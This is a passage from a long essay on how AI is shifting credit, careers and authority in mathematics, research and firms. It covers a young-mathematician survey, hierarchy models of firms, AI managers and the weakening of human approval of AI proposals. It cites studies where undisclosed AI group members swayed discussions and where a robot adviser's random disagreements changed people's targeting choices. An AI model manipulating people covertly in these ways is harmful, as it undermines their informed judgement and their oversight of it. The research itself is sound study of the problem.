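Mathematicians and AI companies still fought over credit for theorems. Mint reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University professor who had been working on Navier–Stokes with an Anthropic mathematician, accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit that collaborator. He also said that OpenAI's parallel effort had built on their work before it was public. OpenAI denied using unpublished research, according to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*. AI companies now want the recognition that used to go to individuals, and a graduate student can't easily compete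 with them for it.

### The early-career survey

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 people from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. The questions covered career plans, motivation, use of AI and what people enjoy about mathematics. The table gives the main results, as read from the survey's charts by The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI.

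| Subject | Gloomier answer | More cheerful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, over the last couple of months | Fell: about 70% | Rose: 9% |
| Getting a tenure-track job | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Motivation to do research | Lower: 77% | Higher: 10% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |

Brandenberger and colleagues also asked how people would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Eighty-six said they would be very unhappy and six said they would be very happy.

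It is easy to misread the first row as meaning that young mathematicians are 70% less likely to stay. It gives the share of people whose chance of staying fell, by any amount. Suppose that out of 100 people, 70 lowered their estimate by 5 percentage points, 9 raised it by 5, and the others left it alone. The average chance of staying would then fall by only about 3 points. If the 70 had each lowered it by 50 points, the average would fall by about 35, and the survey would report the same 70%. (In their conclusion, Brandenberger and colleagues put the share at 75.5%, which does not match the chart.)

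The sample may also be gloomier than the profession as a whole, because people who were upset about AI had more reason to fill in the form. The three researchers asked colleagues elsewhere to forward it to their departments, and it spread further through group chats and word of mouth, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. The researchers call the survey an informal temperature check.

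The question about staying did not mention AI, although the one before it did, so some people may have been thinking of other problems. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), which covers the neighbouring field of theoretical computer science, describes hiring freezes, strained university budgets and unhelpful American visa policy.

The survey was open from 17 September to 8 October, soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Almost everyone answered before the 722 manuscripts appeared, and all did so before the Riemann proof. Respondents may have become more pessimistic since, or they may have got over the first shock. The survey is good evidence that nearly 200 young mathematicians had become less sure of their future within a few months, which is a lot for a small profession. It is weak evidence about the exact proportion.

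The written comments are more informative about status. One person had published papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and said they were good for the CV but "I am not proud of them". This is the achievement gap that Danaher and Nyholm described, in a case where the papers still earn credit. Another said professors had several times sent them AI-generated proofs to check, and found it insulting to go from collaborator to "machine checker". A third wondered how hiring committees would recognise talent if AI could replicate a candidate's papers, and pointed out that senior researchers had proved their expertise before this question arose.

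### Spectators and optimists

Some of the reaction was grief. Mint describes a doctoral student whose online post about a "spiritual crisis" spread widely. The student feared that AI would take the most meaningful part of the work and that mathematicians were becoming spectators. A statistician writing for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics could no longer picture a future in academic research for the people they mentored. Colleagues responded with sympathy and despair but showed little interest in acting.

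Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, had less reason than most to worry about his standing. At the winners' press conference, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said he expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very shortly at what professional mathematicians do.

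The same article draws on interviews with more than 20 people at that month's International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. Many of them were optimistic. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal there, expected people to supply new theories while AI filled in technical details, and he expected mathematicians to count more of the work as technical detail as AI improved. Jordan Ellenberg had made a similar argument in a 2014 book, observing that much of what was once research had become mere computation without putting mathematicians out of work.

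This is a fair description of the past, but whether it continues to hold depends on how fast the boundary moves. A student who spends several years on a doctorate can still build a career on the human side of a boundary that moves every few decades, but if it moves every few months, AI may be able to do the work she trained for before she graduates. The events of 2026 support Tsimerman's view. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, recalls that in January the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at about the level of a contest problem, an assessment that was obsolete by May. Tsimerman also pointed out that people had said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research. The optimists in Philadelphia spoke before the autumn's results.

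Some of them made a different argument, which better AI does not refute. They said mathematics has many purposes besides solving open problems, so people would still have reasons to do it even if machines did it better. One survey respondent was relaxed about AI because they had only ever wanted to know the answers, however they were found. People who feel this way can still enjoy mathematics and will probably keep their self-esteem, but this doesn't help a university decide how many mathematicians to employ. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, distinguishes a threat to mathematicians' career structure from a threat to their function. AI could eliminate many of the jobs while making the function more important than ever, or it could take away much of the function while leaving the jobs looking much the same.

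How much mathematicians benefit from AI also depends on their seniority. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". A tenured professor who proves more theorems with AI adds to an established reputation, but a student who does the same may find that nobody knows whom to credit.

### Rewarding understanding

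The most detailed attempt to change what researchers get credit for comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers also prove theorems. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that authors can now generate papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. The committee feared a flood of papers, many of them mediocre, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

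The committee for STOC's 2027 conference limited each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly so that authors take responsibility for their work and do not submit unfinished drafts. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but the *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human. The committee may reject a badly explained paper without a full review.

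The most unusual rule requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the paper. AI may help prepare the slides, but an author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let them reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The committee calls these rules experiments, and the limit on papers does not seem to have reduced submissions much. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules, and the conference's public list showed 1,665 in November. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 690 hours, or 7 hours for each of the committee's 99 members even if only one member watches each video.

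A video is harder to fake than a paper, but an author could still memorise a script written by AI, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, instead limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they are new to the field's major conferences. This reduces the reviewers' workload but, unlike a video, gives no evidence that an author understands the paper.

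Hiring committees have a similar problem. A group of theory faculty recommends that they consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. It also recommends testing more thoroughly whether candidates understand their work, for instance by having them explain a result at a blackboard. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, mildly endorses this advice and asks why it took AI to put quality over quantity. He has little faith in AI disclosures or recommendation letters as alternatives, because candidates will word disclosures carefully once committees use them to judge people, and many letters now seem to be AI-generated.

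Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that German and Dutch research funders already judge people on a few papers, and that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three. She argues that this removes the incentive to produce many papers, because the fourth and later ones do not count.

This is only partly true, because a candidate with more papers has more to choose from. Suppose the quality of each paper is a random number between 0 and 1. A candidate who has written three papers submits all of them and can expect an average quality of 0.5. A candidate who has generated 12 and submits the best three can expect about 0.85. With 24 papers the figure rises only to 0.92, so the rule does discourage extreme volume, but it still rewards producing a dozen papers over three. In practice quality will probably suffer when people hurry. Questions at the blackboard are a better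 safeguard, since a candidate who generated 12 papers in a year may struggle to explain even the best three.

The July 2026 cut-off also favours established people. A professor can submit as many older papers as she likes, and they remain good evidence of her ability because AI could not have written them, but a student who starts now will never have papers from before the cut-off.

### Digesting results and leaving problems for students

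According to Nautilus, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, argues that mathematicians should value the "digestion" of proofs, which means absorbing them, simplifying them and connecting them to the rest of mathematics. Someone who digests a proof might find the two main ideas behind a thousand pages, give talks about them and write the chapter that students will learn them from. Mathematicians have always done this, but it brought less prestige than proving the theorem. Many now want doctoral programmes to require students to digest and explain a result as well as solve a problem.

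Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a mathematical career if digestion became the main creative task. Some commenters welcomed the prospect of better teaching and exposition. Others suspected that tenured professors were inventing a consoling role for themselves, and one commenter could not imagine anyone paying for digestion on a large scale.

Another suggestion in the survey was to give a suitable problem to a doctoral student even if ChatGPT could solve it. The respondent who suggested this had published a first paper by doing simple but tedious calculations for an older student, and had also gained a mentor. Students need problems that are new but not too hard, and AI is now good at solving those.

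Leaving such problems to students would require restraint from everyone with an AI subscription. In one incident from the survey, a research group had agreed to work on a problem largely without AI. A visiting student heard about it in a meeting and privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Some respondents have stopped sharing unfinished work or listing open problems at the end of their papers, which protects the problems but makes it harder for mathematicians to help one another. A department could instead count a student's solution towards a doctorate even if AI has already found one. That would preserve the training, but the student could no longer claim to be the first to prove the result, which used to bring status outside the department.

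### When AI explains well too

If AI makes good explanations plentiful, rewarding understanding could fail for the same reason as rewarding proofs. For now, AI's mathematical writing is poor. Nautilus calls it "quite primitive" and says people cannot understand most of the 722 manuscripts. One survey respondent's project had stalled for weeks because it depended on an AI-generated paper whose main theorem was unintelligible and whose human authors could not clarify it.

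But AI is already better at answering questions than at writing papers. Another respondent could understand papers much faster because AI answered most questions without having to wait for the next meeting with an adviser, and a third found it probably at least as helpful as an adviser. AI's writing may also improve, given how quickly it learned to prove theorems, so it would be rash to plan a career that depends on writing better than it does.

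A test of understanding would still work when AI can explain proofs well, provided that the candidate takes it without help, as in a chess tournament. If she can answer unexpected questions about a proof, she understands it, even if she learned it from an AI tutor. The test would not show whether she could have found the proof herself. Departments that still care about this would have to set problems under supervision, much smaller than those of research.

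Explanations as a product are more vulnerable. If AI can write an excellent survey of a new field, adjusted to each reader, a human survey will earn its author less credit, just as a human proof now does. Universities would then need another reason to pay mathematicians to understand things. The usual one is that people cannot apply mathematics they do not understand. The Nautilus essay gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to understand several areas of mathematics and ask the right question. The essay's view is that AI could not have done this by itself, but claims about what AI cannot do proved unreliable in 2026. Rewarding understanding is a sensible way to choose between mathematicians, but it may therefore not persuade anyone to employ as many of them.

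### Why other professions may not follow

Mint suggests that mathematicians could create a blueprint for other knowledge work. Some of their experience will probably carry over, especially the difficulty of judging beginners by work that AI could have done, but mathematics is unusual in other respects.

Mathematical results are true or false, and a computer can check a suitably written proof. AI developers can therefore train a model on enormous numbers of attempts and reward the correct ones. No program can check whether a lawyer was wise to settle a case, and a manager may never learn whether a reorganisation was better than leaving things alone. Failure in mathematics also does little harm. An AI system that fails to prove a thousand theorems has wasted some computing time, but nobody would let it learn surgery or run hospital wards by trial and error. AI as Normal Technology's *What will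 be left for us to work on?* (2026) stresses that factors beyond capability determine how AI spreads. These factors are weak in mathematics, where anyone may publish a theorem. Medicine and law have licensing rules, liability and confidential records, so AI is likely to change them more slowly even if it becomes equally good at medical and legal reasoning.

Mathematicians also have more freedom to redefine success than, say, doctors. They mostly write for one another, so if enough of them agree to admire understanding more than proofs, the change has largely happened. Doctors cannot decide among themselves to value understanding a disease over curing it, because their patients want to get better.

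Managers differ most from mathematicians, because few of them owe their position to anything like a proof. Much of their standing comes from being in charge of other people and being the person subordinates have to persuade. AI can threaten that standing without producing anything managers used to write, if subordinates find they can learn more about a decision from it than from their manager.

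## Who directs whom when AI knows more

Subordinates take problems to a manager partly because the manager is more likely to solve them. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano built a model of the firm around this fact. People in the model rise only because of what they know, so it leaves out charm, family connections and most other office politics. But economists can use it to work out precise answers about what happens when a machine knows more than the manager.

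### Workers who ask and solvers who answer

Ide and Talamàs use a version with two levels. Each person has knowledge, z, between 0 and 1. Each problem's difficulty is unknown in advance and equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. A person solves a problem if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so z is also the share of problems she can solve alone.

A worker with z = 0.6 solves six problems in ten and takes the other four to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request costs the solver h units of time, whether or not she finds the answer, where one unit is the time a worker spends on a problem. If she has n workers, they bring her n(1 − z) problems, which take up h × n × (1 − z) of her time. She has only one unit to give, so she can serve

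n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. With h = 0.5, a solver can serve 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5 workers who each have z = 0.6, or 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 workers with z = 0.8. Better workers interrupt her less, so her knowledge reaches more people. For this reason the best solvers end up with the best workers, and pay rises steeply near the top. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described the arrangement from above in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

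### Adding a machine to the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge, and assume far more computing power than human time. An autonomous agent can do whatever a human with the same knowledge can do, as either a worker or a solver. The effect on people depends on whether AI knows about as much as the people who were workers before AI (basic AI) or those who were solvers (advanced AI).

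Basic AI gives firms many cheap AI workers. These often get stuck, so firms need more people to help them and promote their best human workers to do it. When advanced AI can provide answers cheaply, a person in that helping role who knows less than the AI can't tell workers anything they couldn't learn from it for less. She goes back to working on problems herself and asks for help with the hard ones.

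The table shows each person's role and pay, calculated from the model's formulas for an economy in which h is 0.5 and knowledge is spread evenly across the population. One solved problem is worth 1. Even someone with no knowledge earns something, because a solver answers her questions.

| Person's knowledge | Before AI | Basic AI (0.425) | Advanced AI (0.95) | Advanced AI that may only advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
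| 0 | Worker, 0.36 | Worker, 0.27 | Worker, 0.48 | Worker, 0.95 |
| 0.6 | Worker, 0.69 | Solver, 0.68 | Worker, 0.76 | Worker, 0.95 |
| 0.77 | Solver, 0.83 | Solver, 1.20 | Worker, 0.84 | Worker, 0.95 |
| 0.9 | Solver, 1.14 | Solver, 1.65 | Worker, 0.92 | Worker, 0.95 |
| 1 | Solver, 1.58 | Solver, 2.00 | Solver, 2.00 | Solver, 1.09 |

Advanced AI demotes the person with knowledge of 0.77 but raises her pay by about 2%, because she now gets help with problems she could not solve before. Basic AI promotes the person at 0.6 to solver but slightly lowers that person's pay. An economist who inferred changes in rank from changes in pay would therefore get both wrong.

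Most people whom advanced AI demotes also earn less, like the person at 0.9. Only those who had barely qualified as solvers earn more. If AI's knowledge were 0.85 instead of 0.95, every demoted solver would earn less than before.

The most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI, basic or advanced, as long as it knows less than they do. When AI's knowledge level is 0.95, the most knowledgeable person directs 40 agents. The least knowledgeable people gain only if AI is good enough, since basic AI competes for their work and draws the best solvers away to supervise machines. Ide and Talamàs mention some anecdotal evidence for basic AI's effects. In a 2022 survey, lawyers who handle mergers reported that AI had taken over document review and freed junior lawyers to work with clients. In investment banks, researchers found that junior analysts grew more distant from senior partners as AI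 took over tasks that had involved the juniors.

### When AI may only advise

A firm or regulator might bar AI from working on problems by itself and let it only answer questions. Total output then falls, because agents that could have been working sit idle. But the least knowledgeable people do much better than they would with autonomous AI. The AI no longer competes with them for work, and its advice costs almost nothing because the computing power has no other use.

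Limiting AI to advice does not protect human advisers, because advice is what they sell. In the worked example, about 24% of people are advisers ("solvers") before AI. That share falls to 5% with advanced autonomous AI, and to about 0.2% with AI that may only advise, since almost everyone can get good enough answers from the machine. In this model, advice-only AI keeps humans doing the work but leaves very few of them advising others, although many people support it because they think it keeps humans in charge.

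These numbers depend on the generous assumptions that everyone can see exactly how much everyone else knows, AI advice is practically free, and nobody minds taking orders. The pension fund's committee can't see exactly how much an analyst knows, so she may keep her position for years after the model predicts her demotion. She could also lose it too early if the committee overestimates the AI.

### More than one kind of knowledge

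The model also ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge. Whoever knows more can solve every problem that a less knowledgeable person can, plus some harder ones. In reality, people's relative knowledge depends on the subject. A lawyer may know more than her client about case law but much less about the client's business, so neither ranks above the other overall.

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) challenge their own earlier model by giving knowledge two dimensions, with AI ahead in one and humans in the other. A problem can require both. The two sets of abilities then "cannot be ranked". AI tries each problem first and passes those it can't solve to a human, who can be useful without knowing more than the AI overall.

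This changes what happens when AI improves. Suppose AI tries 100 problems, solves 40 and passes 60 to a human expert, who solves 15 of them. AI then gets better at the thing she is good at and solves 30 more problems, of which 5 are ones she used to solve and 25 had defeated them both. She now receives 30 problems and solves 10. Her success rate has risen from 25% to 33%, so an hour of her time is worth more, even though she solves fewer of the original hundred. (AI is plentiful, so she can fill the time she saves with failures from other projects.)

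She benefits because she no longer wastes time on hopeless problems. This benefit disappears if she and the AI can combine their knowledge perfectly, because together they can then solve every problem in the overlap. If AI improved in its weak dimension, it would take over only problems that she was helping to solve, and her pay would fall.

Some experimental evidence suggests that humans and AI are good at different things. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people and Gemini 2.5 agents played a guessing game in groups. Mixed groups found good solutions faster than all-human or all-AI groups. Humans explored more widely, while the agents moved quickly towards whatever looked promising.

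The objection is right about the present and gives good reason to distrust any simple forecast that AI will end up at the top. It is less certain to hold in the future, because it depends on humans staying ahead in at least one dimension that matters, and lists of such dimensions held up poorly in 2026. The newer model also assumes that all humans are identical, so it can't show which of them would lose their place to a colleague.

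### Choosing what to try next

People who think humans will stay ahead of AI in some respect often say it will be in directing work. They expect people to decide what work to do and AI to do it, as in Licklider's partnership.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this claim on AI research. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they measured the last two. To separate taste from programming skill, they had each person or model describe experiments in words, and the same AI coder carried them all out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. The eight tasks included choosing training data for a language model.

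The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently. If an expert needed the full 40 hours to reach a certain score, a model with that advantage would need about 17.

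The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between the eight tasks, but even the low end is above 1. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. AI also benefited from a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

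None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined for novelty contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the experts, like most of the better AI runs, combined known methods. These results don't support the case for human direction on the grounds that people supplied the original ideas.

The test leaves out an important task, which is choosing the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn chose all eight problems and defined success as a number. The director of a research institute has to decide whether a problem deserves three years of other people's work and whether a good answer would help anyone. The coder in TasteVal did not need persuading, but a director also has to persuade a funder and perhaps tell a disappointed team that she is ending its favourite project.

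People who say that humans will keep choosing direction need to specify whether they mean choosing the next experiment or choosing what the experiments are for. AI is already better at the first in some fields, and TasteVal provides no evidence either way about the second. People also have a reason unrelated to ability to keep choosing what experiments are for. Patients know less about medicine than their doctors, but they still have a claim to decide what they want treatment to achieve.

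### Whose ideas prevail

In real organisations, influence, formal rank and a following can belong to different people, whereas the hierarchy model gives all three to whoever knows most. Someone has influence if their suggestions change what the group does, rank if they hold a recognised position above others, and a following if others willingly accept their lead. In *AI is Here to Stay*, Kugler and Aichroth (2026) similarly distinguish leadership that comes with a position from leadership that followers grant. They imagine a workplace in which AI is officially a subordinate team member, but colleagues temporarily let it lead whenever the work depends on complex data.

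In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message from three experiments at an X-ray facility in New York State. In each, one scientist directed a team of AI agents, one of which acted as team lead. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text. An AI-run audit of the messages attributed 20–21% of the ideas to the scientist and 49–57% to the AI lead.

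But 48–61% of the scientist's ideas led to a change in the code, compared with 36–45% of the AI lead's. About half of the scientist's decisions (41–56%) drew on an idea from the AI lead. The scientist was in charge throughout, but much of the job was choosing among the AI's proposals.

It is unclear whether the scientist's ideas did better because they were better ideas or because the agents were doing as they were told, which is what their developers train them to do. The evidence also comes from one scientist at one instrument. Luthra and colleagues recommend that scientists concentrate on high-level scientific questions. That is sensible advice for someone with this scientist's expertise, but it would be less useful to a manager who could not tell a good proposal from a bad one.

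An AI system can also influence a group without holding any rank. In Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, 905 people discussed a survival exercise, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing in online groups of three. The researchers didn't tell them that one or two of the others might be AI. Everyone appeared under a neutral name, such as Kevin or Stuart, and participants were poor at spotting the AI members.

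The contrarian AI teammates made people feel less safe speaking up and worsened the discussion, while the supportive ones improved it. These effects did not depend on how well a person could detect the AI. A manager who chooses a system's tone may therefore be deciding how freely staff talk to one another, probably without thinking of it as a decision about people.

### Being moved by a machine one does not respect

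People often follow advice from machines while denying that the machines deserve to be followed. In two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. A robot adviser then disagreed with some of their answers at random, and participants changed their minds about who was an enemy.

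*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, gives a different impression. Participants made comments such as "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly. The two studies used different tasks, so they may both be right. But this study relied on what people wrote about themselves, while the earlier one observed what they did, and few people would write that they had followed a robot blindly.

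The research that Tsvetkova and colleagues review suggests that people tend to trust an algorithm's advice more than another person's, but may avoid it when they feel it threatens their control over the decision. AI may therefore have the most influence when it ranks lowest, since a manager who would resent an AI boss may accept nearly everything an AI assistant suggests.

### Working for an AI manager

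Giving AI formal rank can lower the status of the people below it. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) asked 229 full-time workers to imagine that an algorithm had replaced their human boss. The workers expected others to respect them less. Later experiments suggested that this is because people assume an algorithm can manage only simple work, and so infer that anyone who reports to one has a simple job. The effect also appeared when a real system, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, gave participants instructions, feedback and money for a brainstorming task.

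GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems of 2026, and as people get used to AI that handles difficult work, they could become less likely to infer that a team managed by AI has low status. They might even infer the opposite if only the best firms could afford the best AI managers. For now, a firm that replaces a manager with AI may lower the status of the whole team as well as that of the manager.

People are less hostile to AI managers when working under them than when asked for their opinions. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in which online workers showed no significant difference in performance, motivation or sense of fairness under human and AI managers. In a survey from the same study, however, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) cites an experiment on moral leadership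 in which people also judged an algorithm's authority to be less fair, trustworthy and legitimate than a human's.

Working for AI can make people tolerate lower pay. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in each of three rounds. After every round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced and paid accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI manager, which followed rules written by people, paid 18 cents. The players managed by AI felt no less fairly treated than those managed by humans and stayed just as motivated.

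With a human manager, players who received a lower rating than they had given themselves felt wronged. With this AI manager, they reacted much less. Dong and colleagues think that people are slower to see disrespect in a decision that seems impersonal. When a human manager delivered ratings after seeing the AI's recommendations, the resentment returned. But a second AI system that paid only 11 cents lowered both players' motivation and their sense of fairness. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes and players could not talk to one another, so it did not test how people react when they learn from coworkers that they are all underpaid.

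These workers complied, but they weren't really following a leader. The interviews in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) show that where AI assigned the work, compliance became the default and deviating caused problems. One manager complained that people who ignored the system's output broke "everything for everyone else". Workers also lost a human manager they could question, bargain with over exceptions and learn from.

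### Leading agents and leading people

If managers can no longer rely on knowing more than their subordinates, they need some other skill. Getting information from others and using it to make decisions may be enough. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) studied this skill in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*. They gave groups puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had failed, and split up the clues so that no member could solve the puzzle alone. A leader had to get the clues from three followers and then decide on an answer. Each of 249 leaders led six groups of people and six groups of AI agents.

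Leaders who did well with AI also tended to do well with people. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for imprecision in the scores. The corrected figure was still 0.69 after the researchers controlled for intelligence, typing speed and skill at the puzzles. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below average solved 10%.

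Successful leaders asked more questions but didn't talk more overall, and their groups took turns more in conversation. Age, gender and education made no difference. This is more encouraging for managers than the hierarchy model, because these leaders succeeded even though their followers always had information the leaders lacked.

But the leaders could put the clues together once they had them. Weidmann and colleagues found that fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, was one of the best predictors of success. A head of research who asks an AI team excellent questions will be in a weaker position if she can't understand the answers. The experiment also assigned the leaders in advance, so none of them had to win followers, and it did not test whether AI would have led the groups better.

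Leading AI was a little less emotional than leading people. Leaders who expressed more positive feeling got better results from humans but not from AI agents, so someone who learns to manage only by leading AI teams might get less practice at encouraging others. Some leaders said strong human followers were better to work with, partly because they offered advice on how to approach the puzzle.

Overconfident people were more willing to lead both AI agents (a correlation of 0.29) and people (0.27). Leaders who judged their own performance accurately got better results with human teams. The same pattern appeared with AI teams but was weak enough to be chance. A firm that puts volunteers in charge of its AI agents may therefore end up with many who overrate their ability to direct them.

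## What authority remains with a person who only approves

A firm whose AI knows more than its managers can still leave the final decision to a manager. There is a good case for the usual arrangement, in which AI proposes and a human decides. The AI adds speed and breadth, while the human knows things that were never recorded, such as which supplier is about to lose its best engineer, and can be held responsible by an injured customer. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, quotes the rule in a 1979 IBM training manual that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

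If the approval arrangement works as intended, people keep both responsibility and control. Whether it works depends on what the person can do besides approve.

### What a real decision requires

Someone who really decides can do five things. The table shows how the pension fund's analyst might be unable to do each of them.

| The decider must be able to | How this could fail for the analyst |
|---|---|
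| Understand the proposal | The draft rests on a forecasting method she has never learned |
| See the alternatives | The draft compares three companies, and the AI had already discarded sixty |
| Judge the proposal | She cannot tell whether 7% annual growth is too optimistic |
| Refuse it | The memo goes to the committee at noon unless she finds a specific error |
| Bear the cost of refusing | She would have to write a replacement over the weekend |

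A person can approve a proposal without fully understanding it, even when no one has made an obvious mistake. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a chain in which an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the result. Each step can drop a few caveats. If each of the three steps before approval kept 80% of the important ones, about half (0.8³, or 51%) would reach the executive.

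A person who only approves also loses alternatives without noticing. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who reviews a shortlist drawn up by AI. Suppose the AI cut 200 applicants to five. The recruiter can choose freely among the five, but no person has considered the other 195.

The right to refuse also depends on procedure, as with the manual that makes analysts justify any departure from the AI system's valuation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) say approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone more senior. Otherwise, they warn, approval may become ceremonial.

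Even a good procedure depends on the person carrying it out. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. An analyst on her ninth memo of the day may lack self-control in this sense because she can no longer concentrate. If her bonus depends on how many memos she signs, she may also be less intent on reviewing them properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work motivating and satisfying could strengthen that intention, though this is hard to do when the job consists only of approving memos.

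### Formal and real authority

Long before AI, economists were studying bosses who approve what they don't understand. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders formally control the board, but the board often follows the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

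In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical at first, at least one of which would be a disaster. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth aB to her on average, where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. In a simple version, a is the chance that they have the same favourite, and the boss gets nothing from the subordinate's favourite if it differs from hers.

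The boss finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. There are then three possibilities:

- If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate says.
- If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

She accepts in the second case because the proposal is worth aB on average, while refusing gets her nothing and picking a project blindly could end in disaster. She could overrule him at any time, but she has no reason to.

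Learning takes effort, and the boss chooses how much to make. If effort costs her kE²/2, a convenient form that makes each extra bit of knowledge dearer than the last, her payoff is

U = EB + (1 − E)eaB − kE²/2

A little more knowledge gains her B − aeB, because she gets her own favourite instead of what the subordinate would have brought her, and it costs her kE. She stops where these are equal, which gives

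E = B(1 − ae) / k

A superior puts less effort into learning when her subordinate is better informed and when his interests are closer to hers. The table shows the results for B = k = 1 and a = 0.9.

| Subordinate informed (e) | Boss informed (E) | Subordinate settles the decision, (1 − E)e | Nobody informed | Boss's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.82 | 4% | 14% | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 | 32% | 22% | 0.65 |
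| 0.95 | 0.145 | 81% | 4% | 0.87 |

As the subordinate improves from 0.2 to 0.95, the share of decisions the boss settles falls from 82% to 14.5%. Her formal authority stays the same. She is much better off, because she gets good projects without studying them. About 8% of all decisions (10% of the 81% the subordinate settles) now go to a project she would have rejected had she known more, but finding those projects would take her more effort than it is worth.

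Human control therefore lowers the boss's payoff in this model. Suppose a rule forced her to stay as well informed as before, with E at 0.82, even though her subordinate now knows the answer 95% of the time. Her payoff would be 0.64 instead of 0.87, about a quarter less. A firm that cares only about results will not accept that loss, and neither will its competitors. People who want humans to keep control need another reason, such as a belief that the 8% includes irreversible mistakes.

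Aghion and Tirole show that a boss is more likely to approve a decision without examining it properly when it is urgent. They give the example of external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they become involved only when it arrives.

### Reading a record of approvals

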